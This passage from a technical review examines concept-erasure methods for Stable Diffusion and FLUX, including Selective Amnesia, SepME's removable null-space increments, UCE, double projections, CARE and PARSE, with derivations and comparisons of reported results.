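| $\lambda = 50$ | 8.41 | 0.142 |
| $\lambda = 100$ | 8.33 | 0.235 |
| $\lambda = 10$, no replay | 126 | 0.737 |

A stronger penalty improved the retained images, and up to $\lambda = 50$ it also improved the erasure, whereas in the linear example a larger $\lambda$ always reduces erasure. At $\lambda = 100$, some of the airplane information returned. FID fell below the original model's because individual images became more realistic while their variety decreased, which Heng and Soh interpret as slight overfitting.

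The penalty was not enough without replay. Removing the replay term at the same $\lambda = 10$ raised FID from 9.08 to 126, and the erasure mostly failed too. This experiment does not test whether weighting by importance helps, because every setting uses the Fisher importances rather than an equal penalty on all weights. The best evidence for such weighting remains the digit experiment of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, which involved learning new classification tasks.

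Heng and Soh also erased celebrities from Stable Diffusion. They replaced Brad Pitt with "a middle aged man", using 5,000 generated images for both the importances and the replay. For prompts that named him, the average probability that a celebrity detector assigned to him fell from 0.606 to 0.075. ESD reduced it further, to 0.020, but 35 percent of its images contained no face, compared with 6 percent for Selective Amnesia. Training took about 20 hours on four GPUs, although preliminary runs achieved similar results in six hours on two. Calculating the importances takes a lot of computation for diffusion models, since each image requires a sum over all the denoising steps.

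Even with the penalty, erasing a concept affected similar ones. After Heng and Soh erased Angelina Jolie by tuning all the layers, pictures of Jennifer Aniston changed slightly, while those of Oprah Winfrey and Jackie Chan hardly changed. Heng and Soh suggest that the model associates Jolie more strongly with Aniston because they look more alike. When they tuned only the cross-attention layers, Aniston looked as she did in the original model, but the erasure was less effective for prompts that evoke Jolie without naming her, such as one for her film character Maleficent. These comparisons rest on a few sample images, and Heng and Soh leave a more precise study of the trade-off to future work.

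## How can several erasures be kept apart and undone one at a time?

A developer who has erased several concepts may later want to restore one. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model owner who removes several artists' styles and then regains the rights to one. G-CiRs can't restore one style alone, because it produces a single weight increment for all the targets. Subtracting that increment brings every style back, and there is no way to tell which part of it removes which style. The owner could start again from the original weights and erase the remaining styles, but would have to repeat this whenever the list changed. Erasing the styles one after another doesn't solve the problem either, because each edit builds on weights that include the earlier ones, so subtracting an early edit also disturbs the later erasures.

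The second part of SepME, called weight decoupling, gives each target concept its own weight increment. The edited model is the original weights plus the increments for the erased concepts, so leaving out an increment restores its concept. Three increments give eight possible models without further training, provided that the increments do not interfere with each other.

### Four conditions on each increment

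For the increment $\Delta\theta_i$ that erases target $c_i$, Zhao and colleagues set four conditions:

1. The correlation loss for $c_i$, described in the previous section, is zero.
2. The empty-prompt prediction is the same as in the original model.
3. The noise prediction for every other target $c_j$ is the same as in the original model.
4. The noise prediction for every remaining concept is approximately the same.

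The second condition protects more than blank prompts, because classifier-free guidance uses the empty-prompt prediction for every image.

Conditions 2 and 3 must hold for every noisy image and every denoising step, and no amount of sampling could check that. Zhao and colleagues therefore freeze everything except the key and value layers, where an edit $\Delta W$ changes the output for a prompt with embedding $E_j$ by $E_j\,\Delta W$, regardless of the image. If

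$$E_j\,\Delta W = 0$$

in all the key and value layers, then every cross-attention layer gives the same output as before, and so does the whole network, whatever the image. A requirement about the outputs of a large network has become a linear equation.

This equation is slightly stricter than necessary, so SepME rules out some harmless edits. For example, adding the same vector to the keys of all 77 tokens shifts all of an image position's attention scores equally, and the softmax cancels the shift.

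The fourth condition cannot be written as an equation because nobody can list every concept. Requiring $E\,\Delta W = 0$ for all possible embeddings would force $\Delta W = 0$, which erases nothing. Zhao and colleagues instead use a weight penalty to keep $\Delta W$ small, which gives unlisted concepts only limited protection.

### Building an increment from the null space

To construct the increment for target $i$, SepME stacks the embeddings of the empty prompt and of all the other targets into one matrix:

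$$A_i = \begin{bmatrix} E_\varnothing \\ E_1 \\ \vdots \\ E_{i-1} \\ E_{i+1} \\ \vdots \\ E_N \end{bmatrix}$$

The next step is to find the *null space* of $A_i$, the set of directions that $A_i$ maps to zero. Let the columns of $S_i$ be unit vectors that span this space, so that $A_i S_i = 0$. The increment is a combination of these columns:

$$\Delta W_i = \beta\, S_i\, C_i$$

Training adjusts only the coefficients $C_i$. Whatever values they take, $A_i\,\Delta W_i = \beta\,(A_i S_i)\,C_i = 0$, so conditions 2 and 3 hold throughout training. All key and value layers take the same text embedding as input, so they can share one $S_i$, but each layer has its own coefficients.

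The coefficients start at zero, and the weight penalty applies to them instead of to the weights. The factor $\beta = 10^{-4}$ keeps the increment small. SepME's learning rate of 0.01 is much larger than the $10^{-6}$ of G-CiRs, but after multiplication by $\beta$ it also moves the weights by about $10^{-6}$ per step along each column of $S_i$.

A hypothetical layer with three inputs and one output illustrates the construction. In this example, the empty prompt has the one-row embedding $(1,0,0)$, Van Gogh has $(1,1,1)$ and Picasso has $(1,1,0)$.

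- Van Gogh's increment must give zero for the empty prompt and for Picasso, so it has the form $(0,0,a)^\top$. It changes Van Gogh's output by $a$.
- Picasso's increment must give zero for the empty prompt and for Van Gogh, so it has the form $(0,b,-b)^\top$. It changes Picasso's output by $b$.

Their sum is $(0,b,a-b)^\top$, which still changes Van Gogh's output by exactly $a$ and Picasso's by exactly $b$. An unlisted painter with the embedding $(1,0,1)$ is not protected, and the sum changes that painter's output by $a-b$.

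The same holds in general. If $M$ is the set of targets whose increments are in use, then

$$E_j\Big(W + \sum_{i\in M}\Delta W_i\Big) = \begin{cases} E_j W + E_j\,\Delta W_j & \text{if } j \in M \\ E_j W & \text{if } j \notin M \end{cases}$$

A prompt for Van Gogh responds to Van Gogh's increment and to no other, so the owner can add or remove the rest freely.

This limits each increment to the part of its target's embedding that lies outside the span of the rows of $A_i$. As in the two-embedding example, erasing a target that closely resembles another takes a larger edit. If a target's embedding were a linear combination of the others, no increment of this kind could erase it. *HOSE* (2026), which describes another projection method, also cautions that related targets may share directions and interact when erased together.

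### How many concepts fit?

Each protected prompt reduces the number of available directions. The SepME paper does not name the version of Stable Diffusion, so the count here assumes version 1, where a prompt's embedding has 77 rows of 768 numbers. With $N$ targets, $A_i$ contains the embeddings of the empty prompt and $N-1$ other prompts, or $77N$ rows in total. If all the rows are independent, $768 - 77N$ directions remain.

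| Targets | Rows in $A_i$ | Free directions, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 231 | 537 |
| 5 | 385 | 383 |
| 9 | 693 | 75 |
| 10 | 770 | 0 |

Three targets leave plenty of room, but ten could use up the whole space, leaving zero as the only increment that satisfies the constraints.

The true limit is a little higher because the prompts share a row. As *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, CLIP's text encoder uses a causal mask, so each token's embedding depends only on that token and those before it. The start token comes first, so its row is identical in every prompt and counts once. Ten targets then give at most 761 independent rows and leave at least seven directions free, while eleven could leave none.

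Padding may reduce the rank much further. The encoder pads a short prompt with end tokens to 77 positions, so most of the rows for a painter's name are padding. *STEDiff* (2026) reports that a single end token is enough to generate an image similar to the one from all of them, which suggests that these rows largely repeat each other. But nearly parallel rows can still be linearly independent, so the rank falls only if the developer treats very small singular values (the amounts by which the matrix stretches different directions) as zero, which makes the protection approximate.

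Leaving the padding out of $A_i$ would free more directions but break the guarantee. Stable Diffusion's cross-attention uses all 77 rows, as *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points out, and the padding rows carry information about the prompt.

*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit for long lists of retained concepts. As the list grows, the null space shrinks, and a developer who needs more directions has to include some that slightly affect the retained concepts. *SPEED* represents each concept as a single vector, so each uses up at most one direction instead of 77, and the method erases 100 concepts at once. The next section covers this method and related ones, such as *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026).

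### Restoring one painter

Zhao and colleagues tested SepME on Van Gogh, Cézanne and Picasso. They trained the three increments together in one experiment and separately in another, with all three targets known in advance. Cézanne's correlation was hard to bring to zero in the key and value layers alone, so they raised his stopping threshold from 0 to 0.00015.

The table shows classifier accuracy for the separately trained increments. Bold marks the painters whose increments are in use.

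| Increments in use | Van Gogh | Cézanne | Picasso | Other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | **0.356** | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.957 |
| Cézanne | 1.000 | **0.320** | 1.000 | 0.891 |
| Picasso | 0.908 | 1.000 | **0.000** | 0.955 |
| Van Gogh, Cézanne | **0.308** | **0.320** | 1.000 | 0.855 |
| Van Gogh, Picasso | **0.308** | 1.000 | **0.000** | 0.957 |
| Cézanne, Picasso | 0.956 | **0.288** | **0.000** | 0.845 |
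| All three | **0.308** | **0.320** | **0.000** | 0.803 |

Removing Van Gogh's increment from the model with all three increments raised his accuracy from 0.308 to 0.956. Picasso stayed fully erased, and Cézanne's accuracy barely changed. Joint training gave the same accuracy for Van Gogh after his increment was removed. With all three increments in use, joint training erased Cézanne more thoroughly (0.180) and Van Gogh slightly less (0.364).

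For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained an increment for each painter with two methods that lack null-space constraints, Concept Ablation and G-CiRs, and added the increments in the same way. Each figure below is the accuracy for one painter after removing his increment and keeping the other two.

| Method | Layers tuned | Van Gogh | Cézanne | Picasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepME, separate training | Key and value | 0.956 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
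| Concept Ablation | All cross-attention | 0.636 | 0.680 | 0.600 |
| Concept Ablation | Key and value | 0.272 | 0.600 | 0.856 |
| G-CiRs | All cross-attention | 0.544 | 0.716 | 1.000 |
| G-CiRs | Key and value | 0.320 | 0.900 | 0.832 |

The paper's text gives 68 and 71.6 percent for Van Gogh, but its table shows that these results belong to Cézanne. The last row is the closest comparison because it uses the same loss and layers as SepME. Without the constraints, the increments for Cézanne and Picasso also removed most of Van Gogh's style, so taking out Van Gogh's increment did not restore that style.

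SepME also did better than starting again from the original model and erasing only Cézanne and Picasso. When Zhao and colleagues did this, Van Gogh's accuracy was 0.700 with G-CiRs and 0.728 with Concept Ablation. However, neither method was set up to preserve Van Gogh's style, whereas SepME's increments for the other two painters were.

The erasures themselves are less impressive, since Van Gogh stays recognisable in about a third of the images. Most of this weakness seems to come from tuning only the key and value layers. When G-CiRs tuned only those layers, without the constraints and with each artist as the only target, it left accuracies of 0.344 for Van Gogh, 0.356 for Cézanne and 0.148 for Picasso. SepME's accuracies of 0.356, 0.320 and 0.000 are no worse overall. G-CiRs erased all three artists more thoroughly when it tuned all the cross-attention layers, but some of those layers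 take the image as input, and the linear equation cannot guarantee anything for them.

Results on objects follow the same pattern. With all three erasure increments applied, accuracy was 0.12 for chain saws, 0.34 for gas pumps and zero for garbage trucks. Restoring one object at a time raised these to 0.96, 0.68 and 0.92, compared with 0.96, 0.80 and 0.94 in the original model. With Concept Ablation's increments, accuracy recovered only to 0.74, 0.46 and 0.80.

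### Are the protected images really unchanged?

If the constraint holds exactly, the increments for Cézanne and Picasso should leave images for "Van Gogh" identical to the original model's, with an LPIPS of zero. The reported values are well above zero, but they hardly depend on which increments are applied. The last column comes from a separate G-CiRs run on Picasso, which stopped after barely changing the weights.

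| Retained painter | LPIPS with either one of the other increments | LPIPS with both | LPIPS after the barely changed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.182 | 0.181 | 0.173 |
| Cézanne | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Picasso | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.181 |

Ordinary spillover would differ between increments and usually grow when two are added. A constant value suggests that the constraint works and that something else separates all these images from the reference set. The last column supports this, because a model with almost no edit shows nearly the same distance. Using different random seeds or numerical settings for the reference images and the later ones could produce such an offset, but Zhao and colleagues do not explain it. An LPIPS of about 0.14 to 0.19 in their tables may therefore mean little or no damage.

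The object tests show a similar offset in accuracy. Accuracy on gas pumps is 0.68 with the chain saw increment, the garbage truck increment, or both, and LPIPS is 0.142 in all three cases, so the drop from the original accuracy of 0.80 is probably not damage from either increment.

The match is not perfect, though. Identical images would give identical scores, but Van Gogh's accuracy as a retained painter is 1.000 with Cézanne's increment, 0.908 with Picasso's and 0.956 with both. The largest gap is 23 of the 250 test images. Rounding errors are one possible cause, since $E_j\,\Delta W = 0$ holds only approximately on a computer and a small difference can grow over many denoising steps.

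### The cost to unlisted styles

The constraints do not protect painters outside $A_i$. With all three separate increments in use, accuracy on the other styles falls to 0.803. The next table compares this with other ways of erasing the same three painters.

| Method | How the increments were trained | Layers tuned | Other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-CiRs | One joint increment | All cross-attention | 0.958 |
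| G-CiRs | Three separate increments, added | All cross-attention | 0.843 |
| G-CiRs | Three separate increments, added | Key and value | 0.791 |
| SepME | Three separate increments, added | Key and value | 0.803 |
| Concept Ablation | One joint increment | All cross-attention | 0.977 |
| Concept Ablation | Three separate increments, added | All cross-attention | 0.783 |

Most of the damage comes from adding increments that were trained separately. Concept Ablation loses almost 20 percentage points this way, and G-CiRs loses more than 11. The null-space constraint itself makes little difference to unlisted styles, where the result is 0.791 without it and 0.803 with it.

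One likely reason is that a joint edit can use the same weight change to erase several painters. Separately trained increments must each erase their target on their own, and their side effects add up. SepME's increments cannot share weight changes in this way even if they are trained together, because each must leave the other targets unchanged. Zhao and colleagues do not report the jointly trained version's accuracy on other styles, so it is unclear whether joint training would reduce the loss of accuracy there.

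A later method had a similar problem with six styles. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) trains a small weight module for each style and merges the modules by plain averaging. The merged model erased the targets with 88.3 percent accuracy and kept 98.8 percent accuracy on content other than styles, but its accuracy on retained styles was only 65.6 percent. The paper attributes the low score to the averaging and suggests that merging the modules more carefully could help.

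### When the targets arrive one at a time

In the separate experiment, the owner knows every target in advance. In practice, new requests may arrive later, and an increment cannot protect targets that are not yet known. Zhao and colleagues tested this case by erasing Van Gogh, then Cézanne, then Picasso, with each increment protecting only the earlier targets. The first increment had nothing to protect, so they trained it with G-CiRs on all the cross-attention layers, without a null-space constraint. They trained the later two on the key and value layers.

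| Increments in use | Van Gogh | Cézanne | Picasso | Other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | **0.228** | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.994 |
| Cézanne | 0.956 | **0.000** | 1.000 | 0.925 |
| Picasso | 0.956 | 1.000 | **0.288** | 0.986 |
| Van Gogh, Cézanne | **0.228** | **0.000** | 0.964 | 0.946 |
| Van Gogh, Picasso | **0.228** | 1.000 | **0.108** | 0.970 |
| Cézanne, Picasso | 0.956 | **0.000** | **0.288** | 0.924 |
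| All three | **0.228** | **0.052** | **0.108** | 0.916 |

The later increments don't affect Van Gogh's erasure, and the classifier's accuracy on him is 22.8 percent in every combination that includes his own increment. But nothing prevents Van Gogh's increment from affecting Picasso, and part of Picasso's erasure comes from it. With all three increments in use, the classifier recognises Picasso in 10.8 percent of his images. After the owner restores Van Gogh, that figure rises to 28.8 percent. Undoing one erasure has therefore weakened another, which SepME is meant to prevent.

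The object tests show the opposite risk, that a concept does not fully return when its erasure is undone. Garbage trucks were the last target, so neither of the earlier increments protected them. Restoring them while keeping the other two erasures gave an accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.92 when all the targets were known in advance. An owner could avoid both problems by retraining the earlier increments whenever a new target is added, but would then lose much of the convenience of separate increments.

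Accuracy on other styles is 0.916, compared with 0.803 in the separate experiment. Weaker constraints could explain part of this, since Cézanne's increment now protects one painter instead of two. They cannot explain the results for Picasso, whose increment protects the same prompts in both experiments but left no recognisable images in one and 28.8 percent in the other. The course of training, including where it stopped, must also have mattered. For objects, accuracy on the other classes was lower with all three iterative increments (0.710) than with the separate ones (0.833).

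### What a removable increment leaves open

The guarantee covers exact embeddings and does not extend to every wording of a concept. If $A_i$ contains the prompt "Van Gogh", the increment leaves that prompt's output unchanged, but a sentence such as "sunflowers in the style of Van Gogh" has different rows. Even the rows for his name change, because CLIP's causal mask makes them depend on the words before it. Distances between embeddings are a poor guide to which other wordings are safe. *CRCE* reports that "dog" is closer to "cat" in CLIP's space (0.419) than to "service dog" (0.533). Zhao and colleagues show sample images for longer sentences but give no separate accuracy for them, so it is unclear how well restoration works beyond the listed prompts. Adding more wordings to $A_i$ would help, but each one could use up another 76 directions.

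The tests also involve only three targets at a time, while *MACE* (2024) and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* report erasing up to 100 concepts. *MACE* trains separate weight modules and combines them in a way meant to avoid interference. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2024) keeps a small module for each concept and adjusts the module's strength to the prompt, so that it affects unrelated images less.

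A removable increment suppresses a concept without deleting the information about it from the model, and anyone who has the increment can subtract it to restore the concept. Zhao and colleagues criticise external plug-ins because malicious users can easily remove them, and the same objection applies to SepME if the owner publishes the increments separately. Releasing only the summed weights makes removal harder, but this helps only if the original weights are private, and Stable Diffusion's are already public.

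## Can an edit avoid the directions that other concepts use?

SepME trains its increments inside a null space. A developer can also calculate the edit to a key or value layer with linear algebra, without training. This takes seconds, and the resulting formula shows how much the edit changes the layer's output for any other embedding.

### A least-squares edit

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from 2024, is an early method of this kind. It redirects each target embedding $t_i$ to an anchor $a_i$ and tries to keep the outputs for a list of retained embeddings $r_j$ as they were. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* restates the objective, which reads as follows when embeddings are rows:

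$$\min_W\; \sum_i \|t_i W - a_i W_0\|^2 + \sum_j \|r_j W - r_j W_0\|^2$$

The second sum is a regularizer. Substituting $W = W_0 + \Delta W$ gives $\sum_j \|r_j\,\Delta W\|^2$, the direction-sensitive penalty from the two-embedding example with $\mu = 1$.

The objective is quadratic, so its minimum has a closed form:

$$W = N^{-1}\Big(\sum_i t_i^\top a_i + \sum_j r_j^\top r_j\Big) W_0, \qquad N = \sum_i t_i^\top t_i + \sum_j r_j^\top r_j$$

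For a single target $t$, the ratio of spillover on $r$ to erasure is

$$\frac{|r\,N^{-1}t^\top|}{|t\,N^{-1}t^\top|}$$

If the target is not a linear combination of the retained embeddings, some $\Delta W$ makes both sums zero, and the concepts on UCE's list don't change. The double-projections paper concludes that UCE can damage even the listed concepts, and compares this to a line of best fit that misses some points. But a fit misses points only if there are too many of them or if something else constrains it.

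UCE therefore causes spillover on its own list in two situations. In one, the list is too short for $N$ to have an inverse, which requires 768 independent embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1. A developer can fix this by adding a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix to $N$, but that amounts to a weight penalty and brings back some spillover. In the two-embedding example with $\rho = 0.9$, the ratio of spillover to erasure is 0.31 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.045 for $\lambda = 0.01$.

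The list may also be varied enough that the target is a linear combination of its members. Suppose the retained embeddings are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the target is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. UCE then changes the target's output by half the intended amount and each retained output by 35 percent of the intended amount.

### Two projections

The double-projection method (DP) replaces UCE's preserve term with a strict constraint. It has two steps, each with its own formula.

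The first step chooses what should replace the target. The developer lists some safe concepts, and DP projects the target embedding onto the subspace they span. If the rows of $S$ are the safe embeddings, the replacement is

$$t^* = t\,S^\top (S S^\top)^{+} S$$

where $^+$ is the pseudoinverse, which still works if some rows depend on each other. The projection removes everything in the target that the safe concepts cannot express and keeps the rest. It gives the point in the safe subspace closest to the target, so the edit has less to change than with an arbitrary anchor. This step is optional, and a developer can name a single anchor as in UCE.

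The second step calculates the edit. Stack the retained embeddings in a matrix $R$ and require $R\,\Delta W = 0$. Let $t_\perp$ be the part of the target perpendicular to every row of $R$. The smallest edit that meets the constraint and sends the target to its replacement is

$$\Delta W = \frac{t_\perp^\top\,(t^*-t)\,W_0}{\|t_\perp\|^2}$$

Multiplying the weight change by a retained embedding $r$ gives zero, because $r\,t_\perp^\top = 0$. Multiplying it by $t$ gives $(t^*-t)W_0$, so the edited layer's output for the target equals the original layer's output for the replacement $t^*$. Both results are exact, and the first also holds for any linear combination of retained embeddings. As with SepME, no such edit exists if the target lies in the span of the retained embeddings. UCE produces a compromise in that case.

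Two of the guarantees weaken in larger problems. With several targets, the fit is exact only if their perpendicular parts are linearly independent. With a long retained list, the developer can leave more room for the edit by protecting only the $k$ strongest directions in $R$. The output for a listed concept can then change by at most the size of the edit times $\sigma_{k+1}$, the strength of the strongest unprotected direction. SPEED makes the same kind of approximation for long lists.

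### What the constraint gains over UCE

The double-projections paper compares DP with four other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing ten kinds of object and the styles of five painters, one at a time. A ResNet-50 classifier scores the objects, and a CLIP-based metric scores the styles. All accuracies in the table are percentages. The original model scores 85.9 on objects and 79.5 on the styles to be erased. ConceptPrune removes neurons associated with the target, and AGE is an adversarial training method.

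| Method | Accuracy on erased objects | Drop on other objects | Accuracy on erased styles | Drop on other styles | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7.2 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 8.8 | 11.2 min |
| ConceptPrune | 5.7 | 32.5 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 6.2 min |
| AGE | 9.6 | 5.6 | 17.2 | 6.7 | 91.4 min |
| UCE | 7.8 | 6.7 | 14.5 | 1.1 | 7.2 s |
| DP | 0.8 | 2.4 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 7.4 s |

DP has the best average in every column except time, where it is 0.2 seconds slower than UCE. Its advantage over UCE in erasing objects comes almost entirely from two classes. UCE left 56 percent of golf balls and 12 percent of cassette players recognisable, and without these two classes its average would be 1.25 percent, compared with 0.75 percent for DP. DP's advantage in retention is more consistent, since it had a smaller drop than UCE for all ten objects. The two methods are close for styles.

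*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* used the same anchor for each object in both methods, so this comparison tests the constraint, not the projection onto safe concepts.

The gap was larger on FLUX, a flow-matching model. UCE left 23.9 percent of the erased objects recognisable and DP 1.0 percent, while accuracy on the other objects fell by 2.2 and 0.6 points. (The paper's text gives 23.9 percent as UCE's drop on other objects, but its table shows otherwise.)

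If the constraint protects the listed concepts exactly, their accuracy should not fall. The paper attributes the remaining drop to a mismatch between the embeddings in $R$ and those that reach the layer. In a real prompt, the text encoder adds a positional embedding $q$ to each token and mixes information between tokens. The layer then receives something closer to $r + q$ than to $r$, and the edit changes its output by $q\,\Delta W$. On FLUX, DP edits the embedding layers, before positional information is added, which may explain the smaller drop there.

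### Removing only part of the target's direction

DP keeps the target's effect on the layer separate from its neighbours' effects, but it still replaces the whole target. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) argue that a developer should first decide which part of the target to remove. Their method, CARE (Covariance-Aware Retained-subspace Erasure), changes the value vectors in cross-attention while the model generates an image and leaves the weights unchanged.

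CARE builds on an earlier method called AdaVD. For each token position, AdaVD records the target's value vector $v_c$ and subtracts the component of the prompt's value vector $v$ that points the same way:

$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{\langle v_c, v\rangle}{\langle v_c, v_c\rangle}\,v_c$$

The gate $\delta$ is close to zero unless $v$ resembles $v_c$, so most prompts pass through unchanged. But the value vector for Bruce Lee contains features of faces in general as well as his own. Subtracting all of it from a prompt for Tom Cruise can therefore damage Cruise's face.

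CARE uses a different direction. Upman and colleagues collect the value vectors of $M$ retained concepts as the rows of a matrix $B$ and calculate

$$d = \Big(\tfrac1M B^\top B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} v_c$$

They then use $d$ in place of $v_c$ in the subtraction, but the gate still compares $v$ with $v_c$. The inverse shrinks the parts of $v_c$ that point in directions the retained concepts use heavily. Classical statistics uses the same construction to find the direction that best separates two groups.

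The parameter $\gamma$ controls how strongly the edit avoids the directions of the retained concepts. When $\gamma$ is very large, the retained concepts have almost no effect on $d$, and the method reduces to AdaVD. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ approaches the part of $v_c$ perpendicular to all the retained concepts, and in that limit the edit leaves every vector in their span unchanged.

In a two-dimensional example of this effect, the first coordinate represents general facial features and the second represents Bruce Lee's identity. His value vector is $(0.9, 0.436)$, the only retained vector is $(1,0)$, and the gate is fully open.

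| $\gamma$ | Change in the retained vector | What remains of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.90 | (0, 0) |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | (0.67, −0.23) |
| Near 0 | 0 | (0.90, 0) |

With a small $\gamma$, the edit removes the identity and leaves the general face. In the middle row, the edit overshoots and reverses the sign of the identity coordinate.

Upman and colleagues tested CARE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the target concept's CLIP score, which measures how well images match the prompt and should fall after erasure. It also shows the average FID of the retained concepts, calculated from Upman and colleagues' results. AdaVD's figures come from its own paper.

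| Erased | CLIP score, original | AdaVD | CARE | Retained FID, AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 28.5 | 20.3 | 19.4 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Van Gogh | 29.2 | 24.9 | 23.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Picasso | 29.1 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Monet | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Bruce Lee | 30.8 | 20.7 | 18.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Marilyn Monroe | 27.7 | 19.9 | 17.7 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Melania Trump | 29.8 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

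CARE improved average retention every time and never weakened the erasure of a single target, but it did worse with several targets. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD.

The metrics also conflict when Snoopy is erased. By FID, CARE preserved SpongeBob better than AdaVD did, but his CLIP score fell from 27.3 to 22.7 with CARE and stayed at 27.3 with AdaVD. Mickey's CLIP score also fell with CARE, from 26.5 to 23.9. Upman and colleagues treat these scores as secondary and don't discuss the drop. It may be a measurement error, because SpongeBob's score was 27.2 when they erased both Snoopy and Mickey. The scores for the retained celebrities don't show a similar drop.

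The tests of $\gamma$ used fewer images and one retained celebrity for each target.

| $\gamma$ | Bruce Lee, CLIP score | Tom Cruise, FID | Melania Trump, CLIP score | Anne Hathaway, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaVD | 18.95 | 11.72 | 22.33 | 6.93 |
| 1.00 | 17.65 | 10.06 | 20.99 | 5.33 |
| 0.50 | 17.27 | 7.56 | 21.17 | 5.64 |
| 0.20 | 17.19 | 6.53 | 21.59 | 5.09 |
| 0.10 | 30.01 | 4.42 | 29.39 | 4.35 |
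| 0.05 | 29.99 | 4.09 | 29.46 | 4.21 |

For these two targets, erasure works when $\gamma$ is 0.2 or higher and fails almost completely at 0.1, although Upman and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as adjusting the balance between erasing and preserving continuously. CARE's exact guarantee for retained concepts holds only as $\gamma$ approaches zero, so it doesn't apply at the values where erasure works.

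CARE takes 1.2 seconds to prepare, and generating an image with it takes 0.7 percent longer than with AdaVD. But because it acts during generation, anyone who has the weights can switch it off, just as they could a safety filter.

### Who chooses the protected concepts?

All these methods need a bank of retained concepts, which the developer has to choose. The simplest way is to write the list by hand. A language model can produce a longer one, or the developer can pick concepts whose CLIP embeddings are close to the target's. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, object that none of these approaches shows how a prompt affects the denoising. Their method, PARSE, queries the diffusion model itself.

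For each token in the text encoder's vocabulary, PARSE forms a prompt such as "a photo of *token*" and records the concept difference inside the denoising network, averaged over random seeds and denoising steps. It then ranks the tokens by how closely their concept differences match the target's. CLIP checks stored images for the top candidates, and tokens whose images consistently show the target go into the erase bank. All other tokens go into the retained bank. For the target "apple", "fruit" may rank highly, but pictures of fruit often contain no apples, so "fruit" stays protected.

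PARSE edits the model by projecting its value vectors. It first removes from the erase bank any component that the retained bank can express, then removes the remaining erase directions from the model's values. It then searches for new embeddings that bring the target back and adds their directions to the erased set, again leaving out any component that the retained bank can express. PARSE builds its index once, which takes about 4.9 hours on several H100 GPUs, and each erasure then takes about 11 minutes on one GPU.

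Saha and colleagues switched off parts of PARSE to see what each contributes. The table gives the percentage of images in which the target still appears, for ordinary prompts and for an attack that optimises a text embedding to recover the target. FID is measured on images generated from general COCO captions.

| Version | Van Gogh, prompt | Van Gogh, attack | FID | Garbage truck, prompt | Garbage truck, attack | FID |
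|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0 | 65.5 | 14.23 | 96.2 | 97.1 | 14.23 |
| Full PARSE | 0 | 6.0 | 14.30 | 0 | 8.6 | 14.42 |
| No ranking by concept difference | 9.0 | 14.0 | 14.65 | 14.0 | 19.0 | 14.75 |
| No image check | 4.0 | 12.0 | 14.55 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 14.68 |
| Neither | 36.0 | 40.0 | 15.05 | 52.0 | 58.0 | 15.10 |
| No protection of the retained bank | 1.0 | 7.5 | 14.40 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 14.55 |

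The way PARSE chooses its banks affects erasure much more than retention. Without the ranking and the image check, Van Gogh's style survives in 36 percent of images. Even removing the protection altogether raises FID by only 0.10 for Van Gogh and 0.13 for garbage trucks, though for nudity FID rises from 14.24 to 15.20.

These FID values are weak evidence about neighbouring concepts, because COCO captions rarely mention a tow truck or a Monet. Saha and colleagues describe FID as a measure of the shift from the unedited model, but that model itself scores 14.23, so they presumably compared the images with photographs. They also measured retention on the concepts in PARSE's own retained bank, where PARSE did better than the other methods. This test covers only the concepts that PARSE protects, so it doesn't show how PARSE would do on a list chosen by someone else.

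Saha and colleagues also replaced the search with Qwen vision-language models of several sizes. The target concept came back more often with every model, including the largest, than with the search. This is the most direct evidence for querying the diffusion model, though it too concerns erasure rather than retention.

Their comparisons with other methods need caution. The baselines have identical scores for Van Gogh and Monet on the measures that both tables report, and the same is true for garbage trucks and parachutes. Separate experiments are very unlikely to produce identical scores, so some of the figures were probably copied.

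*GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the approach, so a developer doesn't need a bank. It estimates the directions in which the network's features vary most across prompts for the target, then trains small added modules with a penalty on any change outside those directions. To decide what an image should still show, it takes the CLIP embedding of the training prompt and subtracts the component that points towards the target. However, the penalty doesn't protect a neighbour that uses the same directions as the target.

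### How much room does a bank leave?

A projection protects the span of its bank. DP's formula shows what happens to everything else. For an unlisted embedding $u$, the output changes by

$$u\,\Delta W = \frac{u\,t_\perp^\top}{\|t_\perp\|^2}\,(t^*-t)\,W_0$$

The fraction is the spillover on $u$ relative to the change in the target. Its denominator shrinks as the bank covers more of the target, so protecting listed concepts can increase the damage to unlisted ones.

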